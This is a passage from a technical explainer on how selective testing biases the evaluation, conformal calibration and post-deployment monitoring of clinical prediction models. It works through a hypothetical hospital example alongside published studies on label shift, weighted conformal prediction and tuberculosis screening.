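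The evidence for a general rule is more mixed. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found a statistically significant relation between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in eight (35%) of the meta-analyses they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent direction. They attribute the variation to mechanisms, such as the mix of patients, that affect both prevalence and accuracy. Selective testing is one way to change that mix.

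Selection certainly affects which thyroid nodules get labelled. According to the review *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, tissue confirmation was generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. The studies left out nodules that doctors were watching, which are presumably more often benign, so cancer was more common among the labelled nodules than among those a model would be used on in practice. Treating this as label shift requires assuming that the cancers surgeons removed look just like the cancers doctors decided to watch, but appearance is one of the reasons for operating.

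### What the label-shift correction does here

Black Box Shift Estimation recovered the outbreak's prevalence exactly. The hospital can try the same method under testing by score, with the 460 tested patients as the labelled source and all 1,000 patients as the unlabelled target. The flag is again "high tier", which includes 80 of the 173 tested sick patients (46.2%), 20 of the 287 tested healthy patients (7.0%) and 100 of the 1,000 patients overall (10%).

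estimated prevalence = (0.100 − 0.070) / (0.462 − 0.070) ≈ 7.7%

The true figure is 20%. The method assumes that the flag picks out 46.2% of all sick patients, which is the rate among tested sick patients, but the true rate is 40%. For healthy patients, it assumes 7.0% when the true rate is 2.5%. The second error matters more because it makes the method attribute most of the high tier to healthy patients.

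With "middle or high tier" as the flag, the two rates are 98.3% and 80.1%, and the flagged share of everyone is 40%.

estimated prevalence = (0.400 − 0.801) / (0.983 − 0.801) ≈ −2.2

A prevalence of minus 220% is obviously wrong. The estimate of 7.7% looks plausible, but the hospital can reject it too, because it has already found 173 sick patients, so at least 17.3% of the 1,000 are sick. If only 77 were sick, the hospital would have tested 224% of them. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* recommends a check of this kind, which rejects any solution that implies a selection probability above 100%.

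A hospital that skipped the check would use 7.7% to calculate weights of 0.077/0.376 ≈ 0.205 for sick patients and 0.923/0.624 ≈ 1.48 for healthy ones. The table shows the result of applying these weights to the tested patients' scores.

| Score | Tested cases | Running count | Weight of each | Running total of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 healthy | 57 | 1.48 | 84 |
| 0.20 | 80 sick | 137 | 0.205 | 101 |
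| 0.30 | 210 healthy | 347 | 1.48 | 411 |
| 0.70 | 90 sick | 437 | 0.205 | 430 |
| 0.80 | 20 healthy | 457 | 1.48 | 459 |
| 0.95 | 3 sick | 460 | 0.205 | 460 |

Take a target of 88%. Without weights, the rank is ceiling(461 × 0.88) = 406, the threshold is 0.70, and the sets cover 95% of everyone. With the weights, the running total has to reach about 405 for "sick" and 406 for "healthy", which it does at a score of 0.30. The middle tier's sets shrink from {healthy, sick} to {healthy}, and coverage among everyone falls to 86%, below the target. Coverage among all sick patients falls from 85% to 40%. The correction has done harm where doing nothing would have worked. (At a 90% target the weighted total at 0.30 would have fallen just short, and the threshold would have stayed at 0.70 by luck.)

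The label-shift formula distorts the probabilities regardless of the target. The model's risks of 5%, 30% and 80% are correct for everyone, but the formula turns them into 0.7%, 5.6% and 35.7%. A doctor who tests at a risk of 10% or more would stop testing the middle tier, which contains 90 of the 200 sick patients. Even with the true prevalence of 20%, the formula gives risks of about 2%, 15% and 62%, which average 12% over the 1,000 patients.

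Lipton and colleagues call their method one of the first things to try, even when label shift doesn't hold. The 7.7% figure shows that this is too strong a recommendation for selective testing. They also suggest correcting only after a statistical test detects a shift in the model's outputs. That would not prevent the error, because the high tier makes up 22% of the people tested but 10% of everyone, so the test would detect a real shift that isn't label shift.

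González and colleagues tried six prevalence estimators on several kinds of shift. Many that worked under label shift failed under other kinds, and none worked under all of them. A simple alternative from their list, which suits covariate shift, is to average a calibrated model's probabilities over everyone. At the hospital this gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 20%, which is exactly right. In the outbreak, it would have given 33% when 60% of patients were sick.

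### What overall coverage hides

Leaving the threshold at 0.70 keeps overall coverage above the target, but the total conceals large differences.

| Coverage at threshold 0.70 | Tested | Untested | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 95% (437 of 460) | 95% (513 of 540) | 95% (950 of 1,000) |
| Sick | 98.3% (170 of 173) | 0% (0 of 27) | 85% (170 of 200) |
| Healthy | 93.0% (267 of 287) | 100% (513 of 513) | 97.5% (780 of 800) |

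The figures in the top row match only by coincidence. The sets cover 95% of the low tier and 95% of the middle and high tiers combined, so changing the balance between these two groups doesn't change coverage. With other numbers, coverage among the tested could be higher or lower than among everyone.

The row for sick patients follows from the testing rule. Every untested patient is in the low tier and gets the set {healthy}, which is correct for the 513 who are healthy and wrong for the 27 who are sick. An audit of only the tested patients would show that the sets cover the sick more often than the healthy, but across all patients they cover the healthy more often.

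Calibrating each class separately, which protected both classes in the outbreak, doesn't solve this. At a 90% target, the threshold for "sick" is the score at rank ceiling(174 × 0.9) = 157 among the tested sick, which is 0.70, and the resulting sets cover only 85% of all sick patients. When the hospital tested everyone, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.95 and covered all of them. The method can miss up to about a tenth of the sick patients it calibrates on. The low tier now supplies only 1.7% of those patients, so the method can leave out the whole tier and still meet its target on the tested sick. The guarantee requires the tested sick to be exchangeable with all the sick, and they aren't when the hospital chooses whom to test by score.

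### What unlabelled data can reveal

The hospital knows the tier of all 1,000 patients, which is enough to refute label shift. As *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) explains, under label shift the target's feature distribution is a mixture of the source's feature distributions for each class. The low tier contains 1.7% of the sick patients who were tested and 19.9% of the healthy patients who were tested, so under label shift it would contain between 1.7% and 19.9% of all patients, but it contains 60%.

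The impossible estimate of −2.2 came from the same contradiction. The "high tier" flag alone did not reveal it, because one equation with one unknown usually has a solution, and this one happened to lie between zero and one. The contradiction appears in the other tiers. Under label shift, a prevalence of 7.7% implies 185 patients in the low tier and 715 in the middle, but the hospital has 600 and 300.

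Passing such a check would prove much less, because covariate shift could also have produced the outbreak's tier counts. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the labelled source and the target's features is not enough to identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. Further assumptions must determine the probability of each label given the features in the target. Coverage among everyone depends on that same unknown probability.

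Unlabelled data are even less useful for distinguishing testing based on the score from testing based on unrecorded information. Covariate shift allows any mix of features among the untested, so the number of untested patients in each tier can't contradict it. In the example, the doctor tested 120 low-tier patients and found 15 of them sick. If the choice had depended only on the score, 12.5% of the other 480, or 60 patients, would be sick too. Only 15 are, because the doctor had picked out half of the tier's sick patients by eye. The recorded features of those 480 patients are the same either way.

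The model predicted a 5% risk for the low tier, and the tests found 12.5%. That gap is a hint, but a model that underestimates risk would produce the same one. The hospital can learn more from how its tests are ordered. If software orders them from the score alone, with known probabilities and no way for a doctor to intervene, the hospital knows from the procedure itself that testing depends only on the score. If doctors can add or cancel tests for reasons they don't record, the hospital can only assume this.

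## Weighting tested cases by their chance of being tested

When the hospital tests by score, the risk within each tier stays correct, and only the mix of tiers among tested patients changes. The hospital knows how the mix changed, because it tests one in ten low-tier patients and every patient in the other tiers. If each tested low-tier patient counts as ten, the tested group has the same mix as the full 1,000. Medical statisticians used this kind of correction for diagnostic tests long before anyone applied it to prediction sets.

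### Verification bias in diagnostic studies

Verification bias arises when researchers treat verified patients, those who got the definitive examination, as typical of everyone who took a diagnostic test. It is still common. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, the thyroid review discussed earlier, rates 31 of its 49 studies at high risk of this bias, and the reviewers warn that it may inflate sensitivity.

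Begg and Greenes corrected for verification bias by taking the share of sick patients among verified patients with a given test result and applying it to everyone with that result. This works if, among patients with the same result, the verified ones are as likely to be sick as the unverified ones.

At the hospital, 3 of the 60 tested low-tier patients are sick. If the same 5% rate holds for all 600 low-tier patients, 30 of them are sick, which is the same as counting each of the three as ten. With the 90 sick patients in the middle tier and the 80 in the high tier, the total is 200, which matches the true number. The prediction sets with threshold 0.70 contain "sick" only in the middle and high tiers, so they cover 170 of the 200, or 85%. Without the correction, coverage among the sick appeared to be 98.3%.

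### Weighted conformal prediction

The correction above measures the coverage of existing sets. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of weight to choose the threshold. The weight of a calibration case is the probability of its features in the target population divided by their probability in the calibration data.

Let π(x) be the testing probability for features x. If the target is everyone, Bayes' rule gives

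P(x) / P(x | S = 1) = P(S = 1) / π(x).

If the target is the untested, it gives

P(x | S = 0) / P(x | S = 1) = [(1 − π(x)) / π(x)] × [P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)].

Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the threshold, so each tested case can have weight 1/π(x) if the guarantee is for everyone, or (1−π(x))/π(x) if it is for the untested. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) derives these weights for medical treatments, where researchers see the outcome under treatment only for treated patients. At the hospital, the weights for a guarantee covering everyone are 10 in the low tier and 1 in the others. For a guarantee covering the untested, they are 9 and 0, since every untested patient is in the low tier.

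The threshold for a new case with features x is the smallest score t at which

total w(Xᵢ) over tested cases with rᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1−α) × [total w(Xⱼ) over all tested cases + w(x)].

If no score satisfies this, the prediction set contains every label. The label-shift correction had the same form, but its weights depended on the label, whereas the weights here depend on features, which the hospital also knows for the new patient.

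| Score | Tested cases | Running count | Weight of each | Running total of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 healthy | 57 | 10 | 570 |
| 0.20 | 80 sick | 137 | 1 | 650 |
| 0.30 | 210 healthy | 347 | 1 | 860 |
| 0.70 | 90 sick | 437 | 1 | 950 |
| 0.80 | 20 healthy | 457 | 1 | 970 |
| 0.95 | 3 sick | 460 | 10 | 1,000 |

The last column matches the running totals from when the hospital tested all 1,000 patients. At a 90% target, the threshold is 0.70 with or without weights. At a 99% target without weights, the rank is ceiling(461 × 0.99) = 457 and the threshold is 0.80, which covers 99.3% of tested patients but only 97% of all patients and 95% of untested patients. With weights, the running total has to reach 999.9 for a new low-tier patient and about 991 for anyone else. The threshold is then 0.95, and every patient gets both labels.

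Weighting also corrects the separate thresholds for each class. If labels are missing at random, sick patients in each tier are tested with that tier's testing probability, so the same weights apply within the class. The tested sick have a total weight of 80 + 90 + 30 = 200, of which 170 lies at scores up to 0.70. A 90% target requires a weight of at least 0.9 × 201 = 180.9, so the threshold for "sick" is 0.95 instead of 0.70. Coverage among all sick patients rises from 85% to 100%, again because every set includes "sick".

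### Why the weights restore the guarantee

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases. Tibshirani and colleagues replace this assumption with weighted exchangeability, which allows some cases to be more likely than others to be the new one.

Suppose the pile holds n tested cases and one new case from the target population. If case i is the new one, the probability density of the pile is w(Xᵢ) multiplied by a product over all n+1 cases. That product is the same whichever case is new, so the probability that case i is the new one is

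w(Xᵢ) / total weight of all n+1 cases.

The new case's score is therefore at or below the weighted (1−α) quantile of all n+1 scores with probability at least 1−α. The new score is unknown, so the method assigns the new case's weight to the largest possible score. As in the unweighted proof, this substitution doesn't affect whether the new score falls at or below the threshold.

Counting the new case's weight can change a prediction set. Suppose the random tenth of the low tier had contained only one sick patient instead of three. The tested sick would then have a total weight of 180, with 170 still at scores up to 0.70. Without the new case, a 90% target would require only 162, so the low tier's sets would leave out "sick". A new low-tier patient adds 10, which raises the requirement to 0.9 × 190 = 171. Since 170 falls short of that, the sets would include "sick".

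### What the correction assumes

Weighting requires the labels to be missing at random. As Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen note in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022), this cannot be tested from the data without some further condition. The requirement fails for the doctor who tested partly on unrecorded appearance. That doctor tested 20% of the low tier, 80% of the middle and all of the high, so the weights are 5, 1.25 and 1. These weights are right given the tiers, but applying them to the 15, 78 and 80 sick patients found gives an estimate of about 253, when the true number is 200. Most of the excess is in the low tier, where the estimate is 75 and the true number is 30.

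Overlap is necessary because the weights divide by the probability of being tested, which can't be zero. Lei and Candès point out that the guarantee still holds trivially without overlap, since a new case with an infinite weight gets a set containing every possible outcome. A hospital that tested nobody in the low tier would have to give all 600 of those patients both labels. Lenders often face this situation, which a later section covers.

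Weighting also requires testing probabilities that are known or well estimated. In a randomised trial, researchers set these probabilities themselves, so coverage is at least 1−α for any sample size. Randomising a deployed model's alerts can provide the same guarantee.

Otherwise, the hospital can estimate the probabilities by predicting who gets tested from everyone's features, which requires no diagnoses. Tibshirani and colleagues tried estimated weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the cases to be predicted to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary prediction intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two methods. In simulations by Lei and Candès, where the chance of observing an outcome was always between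 25% and 50%, estimated weights kept coverage close to a 95% target in all eight settings.

Lei and Candès prove that errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most half the errors' average absolute size, when the weights are scaled to average one among tested cases. If the hospital believed it was testing 20% of the low tier instead of 10%, it would use a weight of 5 instead of 10, and the bound would allow coverage to fall by up to 17 percentage points. With three tiers, the hospital would notice the mistake because the 60 tested low-tier patients would represent 300 patients, but the tier has 600. Such a mismatch is much harder to find with dozens of features.

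Yang and colleagues show that no method can avoid this dependence. Their result applies when the features and outcomes vary continuously and neither the testing probabilities nor the distribution of outcomes given features is known. Any method that guarantees coverage among the untested at a fixed sample size, whenever labels are missing at random, must include almost every possible outcome in its prediction set with probability at least 1−α. If outcomes can be any number, the average prediction set is infinitely large. Useful guarantees with estimated probabilities are therefore approximate and hold only as the sample grows.

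### How large weights shrink the sample

The 460 tested patients stand for 1,000, but they carry less information than 460 equally weighted patients would. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

At the hospital, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 60 × 100 + 400 = 6,400, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/6,400 ≈ 156. By the earlier variance formula, the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target rises from about 1.4 percentage points to 2.4. The 173 tested sick patients have an effective sample size of 85, and the estimate for the low tier depends on three of them. In about 4% of random draws, the hospital would find no sick patients in that tier, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

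Rarer testing makes this much worse. If the hospital tested one low-tier patient in 100, it would have six tested low-tier patients, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size of its 406 tests would be about 17. At a 95% target, every new low-tier patient would get both labels regardless of the scores, because the new patient's own weight would be more than 5% of the total.

The formula predicted the spread of coverage well in the wing-noise experiment. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the formula gave, coverage varied about as much as it had with weights.

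Yang and colleagues found a more severe problem when they used an estimated probability of observing the outcome to weight the same kind of data. The weighted intervals were infinitely long more than 90% of the time, and more than half the time in a simulation. Analysts often cap extreme weights to prevent this, but capping introduces its own error. Capping the hospital's weights at 5 would raise the effective sample size from 156 to 258, but it would cause the same error as wrongly assuming that the hospital tests 20% of the low tier.

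### Combining weights with an outcome model

The hospital could also estimate coverage among the untested without any weights. It would need an outcome model m(t, x), which gives the probability that a case with features x has a score of t or less, and would average m over the untested patients. That estimate is only as good as the outcome model. Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches by using tested cases to correct the outcome model's errors:

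estimated coverage = average of m(t, X) over the untested + (1/number untested) × total of w(X) × [1 if r ≤ t, otherwise 0, minus m(t, X)] over the tested.

Here w(x) = (1−π(x))/π(x). The threshold is the smallest t at which the estimate reaches 1−α. The method is doubly robust, meaning it gives the right coverage in large samples if either the testing probabilities or the outcome model is right.

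At a threshold of 0.70, the hospital's sets cover 95% of its 540 untested patients. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 90%. Among the 60 tested low-tier patients, it predicts that 54 have scores of 0.70 or less, but 57 do. With the correct weight of 9, the correction is 9 × 3/540 = 0.05, which raises the estimate to 95%. If the outcome model had correctly predicted 57, the correction would have been zero, whatever the weight.

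Now suppose the outcome model and the weight are both wrong, and the hospital uses a weight of 4 because it believes it tests 20% of the tier. The correction is 4 × 3/540 ≈ 2.2 points and the estimate is 92.2%. The remaining error of 2.8 points is the outcome model's error of 5 points multiplied by the weight's relative error of 5/9. Yang and colleagues prove a similar general bound on the loss of coverage, which depends on the product of the two errors plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows, so two moderately good models can give a small loss.

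*Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) tests this in a simulation with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target. The simulation's models are badly wrong by design, and include an outcome model that ignores the features. The table shows average coverage among cases with missing outcomes.

| Method | Only testing probabilities right | Only outcome model right | Both right |
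|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 87.9% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| Outcome model alone | 33.7% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Combined estimate | 87.6% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| Combined estimate with a small-sample correction | 93.2% | 95.5% | 94.8% |

The combined estimate avoided both large failures but still fell slightly below 90%, since its guarantee is for large samples. The last row shows a new method by Paul and colleagues that first estimates a rough threshold on separate data and holds the outcome model fixed at that threshold. This lets them add an allowance for the new case, much as ordinary conformal prediction does, but it makes the sets larger than the target requires. The simulation didn't include a case with both models wrong, where double robustness doesn't guarantee reaching the target.

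Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning*, allow several candidate models for the testing probabilities and several for the outcomes. They weight the tested cases so that averages based on each candidate match the averages over everyone. In large samples, one correct candidate of either kind is enough. Both this method and the doubly robust one still require the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions.

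### Guarantees for a particular group of untested cases

The guarantees so far average over all the ways testing might have turned out, but a hospital may care more about the particular patients it didn't test. *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) gives a guarantee on average coverage across all untested cases, conditional on which cases were tested and each case's approximate chance of being tested.

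Their method, pro-CP, sorts cases into bins with similar testing probabilities. Grouping by features alone could violate the missing-at-random assumption. For example, if the hospital merged its low and middle tiers, 26% of the tested patients in the merged group would be sick, compared with 13% of all patients in the group. Merging the middle and high tiers would not violate the assumption, because the hospital tests everyone in both.

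Within a bin, tested and untested cases are nearly exchangeable. The method therefore weights each tested score by the share of its bin that is untested, and treats the unknown scores as the largest possible. If the testing probabilities are known and the odds of testing within a bin differ by less than a factor of 1+ε, coverage is at least 1−α−ε. Lee and colleagues handle the untested cases in small batches so that the unknown scores don't make every set too large to be useful.

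A second version, pro-CP2, also limits how much coverage varies between datasets by bounding the average squared share of untested cases that the prediction sets miss. Lee and colleagues compared the two versions on the wing-noise data and on a study of job seekers that measured depression after a training workshop. They used known probabilities to hide about a quarter of the outcomes in each dataset and set an 80% coverage target.

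| Data | Method | Average coverage among the untested | Runs with at least 80% coverage | Average of the median interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | pro-CP | 84% | 88% | 9.2 |
| Wing noise | pro-CP2 | 90% | 99.8% | 10.6 |
| Job seekers | pro-CP | 84% | 84% | 1.5 |
| Job seekers | pro-CP2 | 90% | 99.8% | 1.8 |

Estimated probabilities gave similar or slightly higher coverage. But the researchers hid the outcomes using a formula based on recorded features, so the outcomes were missing at random by construction. The experiments show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions would hold for a real hospital or employer.

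### Using records that the model doesn't see

The missing-at-random assumption is easier to defend if the weights use everything that influenced testing, including information the prediction model never receives. Suppose a doctor tests all 24 low-tier patients who look unwell and one in six of the other 576, and notes each patient's appearance in the chart. The doctor finds 12 sick patients in the first group and 3 in the second. Weighting by tier alone counts each of these 15 as five patients, because 120 of the 600 were tested, and gives an estimate of 75 sick patients. Weighting by tier and appearance gives 12 + 3 × 6 = 30, the correct number.

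Paul and colleagues build this kind of information into their method for coarsened data, meaning data with some values missing or only partly recorded. The extra variables are needed only for calibration, so a new patient's prediction set can still depend on the model's original features alone. Their main example is a long study in which patients drop out between visits. At each stage, either the probability of staying in the study or the outcome model must be right. Two visits between the start and the final outcome make three stages, so any of 2³ = 8 combinations of correct models would be enough. The method doesn't cover cases where dropout depends on something unrecorded.

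## Monitoring a model that influences which tests are ordered

A hospital can monitor a deployed model by comparing its predictions with new test results. But if the model's advice changes which tests doctors order, those results come from an unrepresentative set of cases, and the hospital can mistake a working model for a failing one, or the reverse. Corbin and colleagues measured how large the error can be by simulating the use of three models on Stanford hospital records.

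### How a working model comes to look broken

The models predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, so that doctors can skip tests with predictable results. They cover haematocrit (the share of blood volume that is red cells), troponin I (a protein that indicates heart damage) and sodium. For each test, the researchers sampled 10,000 orders a year from 2015 to 2020. They trained the models on the first four years, used 2019 to select the best version and kept 2020 to evaluate it. In 2020, 79% of the haematocrit results, 57% of the troponin results and 27% of the sodium results were abnormal.

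In the simulation, an alert advises a doctor against a test they have ordered when the model predicts the result with high confidence, for example when the predicted chance of an abnormal result is above 90% or below 10%. A cancelled test has no result, so labels go missing for the cases with the most confident predictions.

Corbin and colleagues tracked the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures discrimination, or how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

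At the example hospital, the 200 sick and 800 healthy patients form 160,000 pairs. The sick patient is in the higher tier in 113,700 pairs and in the same tier in 37,600. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (113,700 + 18,800)/160,000 ≈ 0.83. Suppose the hospital now shows an alert against testing whenever the model gives either sick or healthy a probability of at least 80%, as it does in the low and high tiers. If doctors always comply, they test only the middle tier. Every patient there has the same predicted risk, so the AUROC among tested patients is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, even though the model is as good as before.

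The Stanford models give finer-grained predictions than three tiers, and the effect was smaller. But AUROC among the observed results still fell up to 20% below its true value. Corbin and colleagues warn that this could lead a data science team to scrap a successful tool.

### What each kind of selection distorts

Whether a measure can be trusted depends on how the labels went missing. Besides sensitivity, the earlier simulation by Corbin and colleagues tracked AUROC and positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) under five selection rules. Its model was perfectly calibrated, with a true AUROC of 0.84 and a true positive predictive value of 75%. The simulation also used a calibration plot to compare the average prediction with the share of positive cases in each of five bins.

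| Labels that remain | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Calibration plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| All negative cases, half the positive ones | 0.84 | 61% | Model seems to overestimate risk |
| All positive cases, half the negative ones | 0.84 | 86% | Model seems to underestimate risk |

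Selection by features (the hard and easy rows) distorts both AUROC and sensitivity, but selection by label distorts neither. AUROC is unaffected by selection by label because it doesn't depend on how many positive and negative cases there are. Selection by label does distort the calibration plot, while selection by features does not.

The plots stayed intact partly because the simulation made the model's risk correct for every combination of features. A model that is right only on average, overestimating some patients' risk and underestimating others', could look miscalibrated if selection favoured one of these groups. Conversely, Corbin and colleagues point out that a model fitted to labels selected by outcome may have a good calibration plot even though its risk estimates are wrong for the full population.

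They did not study prediction sets, but the same reasoning applies. Selection by label should preserve class-conditional coverage but distort marginal coverage, as label shift does. Selection by features should preserve coverage among patients with the same features, but it can distort both marginal and class-conditional coverage. A good calibration plot for tested patients is therefore no evidence that the sets cover all patients as often as they cover tested patients.

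Coverage among tested patients can be lower or higher than coverage among all patients. Suppose the hospital fixed its prediction sets before it introduced the alerts, and doctors now test only the middle tier. With an 85% target, those patients had the prediction set {healthy}, so coverage among the tested is 70%, which is a false alarm because coverage among everyone is 86%. With a 90% target, their prediction set contained both labels, so coverage among the tested is 100%, which is falsely reassuring because coverage among everyone is 95%.

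### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues propose that the software withhold each alert with a small, known probability, so that the test goes ahead. They weight each result from a withheld alert by one divided by that probability, and give results for orders that would never trigger an alert a weight of one. This is the weighting by testing probability described earlier, with probabilities that the hospital sets itself.

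Doctors will also override some of the alerts they see, and the tests that go ahead produce results too. Corbin and colleagues treat these results as missing, because a doctor may override an alert for a reason that isn't in the records, and weighting by the average override rate could then give the wrong answer. Using only the results from withheld alerts makes the labels missing at random by design.

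If the example hospital withholds 10% of its alerts, it tests on average 60 patients from the low tier, 300 from the middle tier and 10 from the high tier. Results from the low and high tiers get a weight of 10.

| Measure | Everyone | Tested, every alert shown | Tested, 10% withheld, unweighted | Tested, 10% withheld, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Coverage, 85% target | 86% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
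| Coverage, 90% target | 95% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Coverage among the sick, 90% target | 85% | 100% | 97% | 85% |

In the Stanford simulations, weighting recovered the true AUROC at every alert threshold and withholding probability. With 5% of alerts withheld, the unweighted AUROC first fell as the researchers lowered the alert threshold from 99% certainty towards 51%, then rose again. At the lowest thresholds nearly every order triggers an alert, so nearly all the remaining labels come from the randomly withheld 5%, which is a fair sample. A monitoring team could therefore see the unweighted AUROC improve only because the hospital made its alerts more frequent.

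Small withholding probabilities make the weighted estimate unstable. At 10%, the example hospital's 370 results have an effective sample size of about 137. At 1%, the hospital would have about seven results from withheld alerts, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 14. The 2023 paper *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* describes AUROC as a coarse measure that is slow to reveal a change, and notes that estimating it requires overlap. Withholding guarantees overlap only for orders that reach the alert system. If doctors learn from the alerts and stop ordering some tests altogether, those cases drop out of the monitored population, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

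The burden on patients is extra testing. At 10%, 70 of the hospital's 1,000 patients would have a test that an alert would otherwise have discouraged. On average, those tests would also show that the model had wrongly placed three sick patients in the low tier and two healthy ones in the high tier. Withholding an alert never denies anyone a test, so the burden is small when the test is a blood sample. Withholding alerts would be much harder to justify if the definitive test were a biopsy.

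*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports Stanford's randomised pilot of a system whose alerts discourage repeat blood counts when it predicts stable results. The pilot covered 9,270 admissions in eight units at two hospitals. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts within 52 hours of an alert, compared with 1.82 in the control group. This was a 15% reduction, with no adverse effect on the safety outcomes.

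The pilot was designed to measure the effect of the alerts, but a control group can also supply labels that the alerts haven't influenced. The modest reduction in testing suggests that selection is milder in practice than in the simulation, where every displayed alert removed a label. The reduction also means that many of the remaining labels after an alert come from doctors who decided to test anyway.

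### Telling a real decline from an artefact

A fall in AUROC may be a side effect of the alerts, but performance also falls for ordinary reasons, so dismissing it would be a mistake. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran twelve models that predict laboratory results at Stanford for about five weeks without showing doctors any predictions, so the models could not affect which tests went ahead. AUROC was still generally several points lower than on historical data, falling from 0.88 to 0.83 for haemoglobin and from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium. For example, the patients may have changed, or the archive may contain data that are not available at the moment of prediction.

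Such a silent trial gives the hospital a baseline from before selection begins. Once the alerts are on, randomly withholding some of them can show whether performance among all orders has changed from that baseline. The alerts could cause a real decline. The three models in the 2022 simulation use recent laboratory results as inputs, so cancelling tests may leave later predictions with less information. The simulation didn't include this effect.

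*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists separating outside changes from the model's own effects as an unsolved problem. A change in the patient population can easily mislead, as the paper's example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows. A model there that predicts suicidal behaviour flagged a median of 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021, that number jumped to 136 after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, it was only 22.

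Formal statistical tests don't remove this ambiguity. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They propose comparing data from before and after deployment with hypothesis tests that control the rate of false alarms. One test raises an alarm if performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

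performance before − performance after > τ.

The framework addresses the scarcity of labels, but it assumes that the cases in each period are independent draws from the population of interest. Selective testing breaks that assumption. At the example hospital, predicting the likelier label for each patient gives the right answer for 86% of all patients, but for only 74% of the 370 patients tested when the hospital withholds 10% of alerts. With 1,000 labelled patients from before deployment and a tolerance of five percentage points, the observed fall exceeds the tolerance by about 2.7 standard errors, so the statistical test leads to the conclusion that the model has deteriorated. That conclusion is wrong, and collecting more labels in the same way would make it seem more certain.

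The statistical test would be valid only for the claim that accuracy has fallen among tested patients. To check whether accuracy has fallen among all patients, the hospital would need to use weighted averages and allow for their larger variance.

The test that Dolin and colleagues propose for changes in patients' features needs no diagnoses, so it still works if the hospital applies it to everyone, although it can't show whether the predictions have become worse. They also suggest choosing which cases to label, often those the model is least certain about. After alerts like Stanford's, that would add labels mainly where they already exist, because doctors still test the uncertain cases. Dolin and colleagues criticise conformal monitoring because exchangeability is fragile in healthcare, but selective labels undermine their own performance tests for much the same reason.

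### Tuberculosis screening with no tests below the threshold

Some screening programmes already use chest X-ray software for tuberculosis to choose who gets a confirmatory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that refers people for a sputum test if their score exceeds a threshold.

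This affected accuracy estimates in a larger study in Uganda. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people with qXR, software that scores each X-ray from 0 to 1 (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*). For most of the study, people who scored above 0.1 were asked for sputum for a molecular test called Xpert. The 83% who scored below 0.1 were never asked for a sample. Of the 7,219 people with valid test results, 382 were positive.

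The researchers therefore had to assume what percentage of the untested people would have tested positive. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on a Ugandan study that tested everyone, and their highest was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence.

| Population and assumption | AUROC | Sensitivity at a score of 0.5 | Specificity at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1% of those below 0.1 positive | 0.92 | 79% | 95% |
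| Everyone, 0.3% of those below 0.1 positive | 0.83 | 66% | 95% |

Counting only the people with test results would give a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 66%. The sensitivity is slightly inflated because not everyone with a score between 0.1 and 0.5 was tested in the early months of the study. These figures would make the software seem better than it is at finding tuberculosis, and much worse than it is at ruling it out in people who don't have it.

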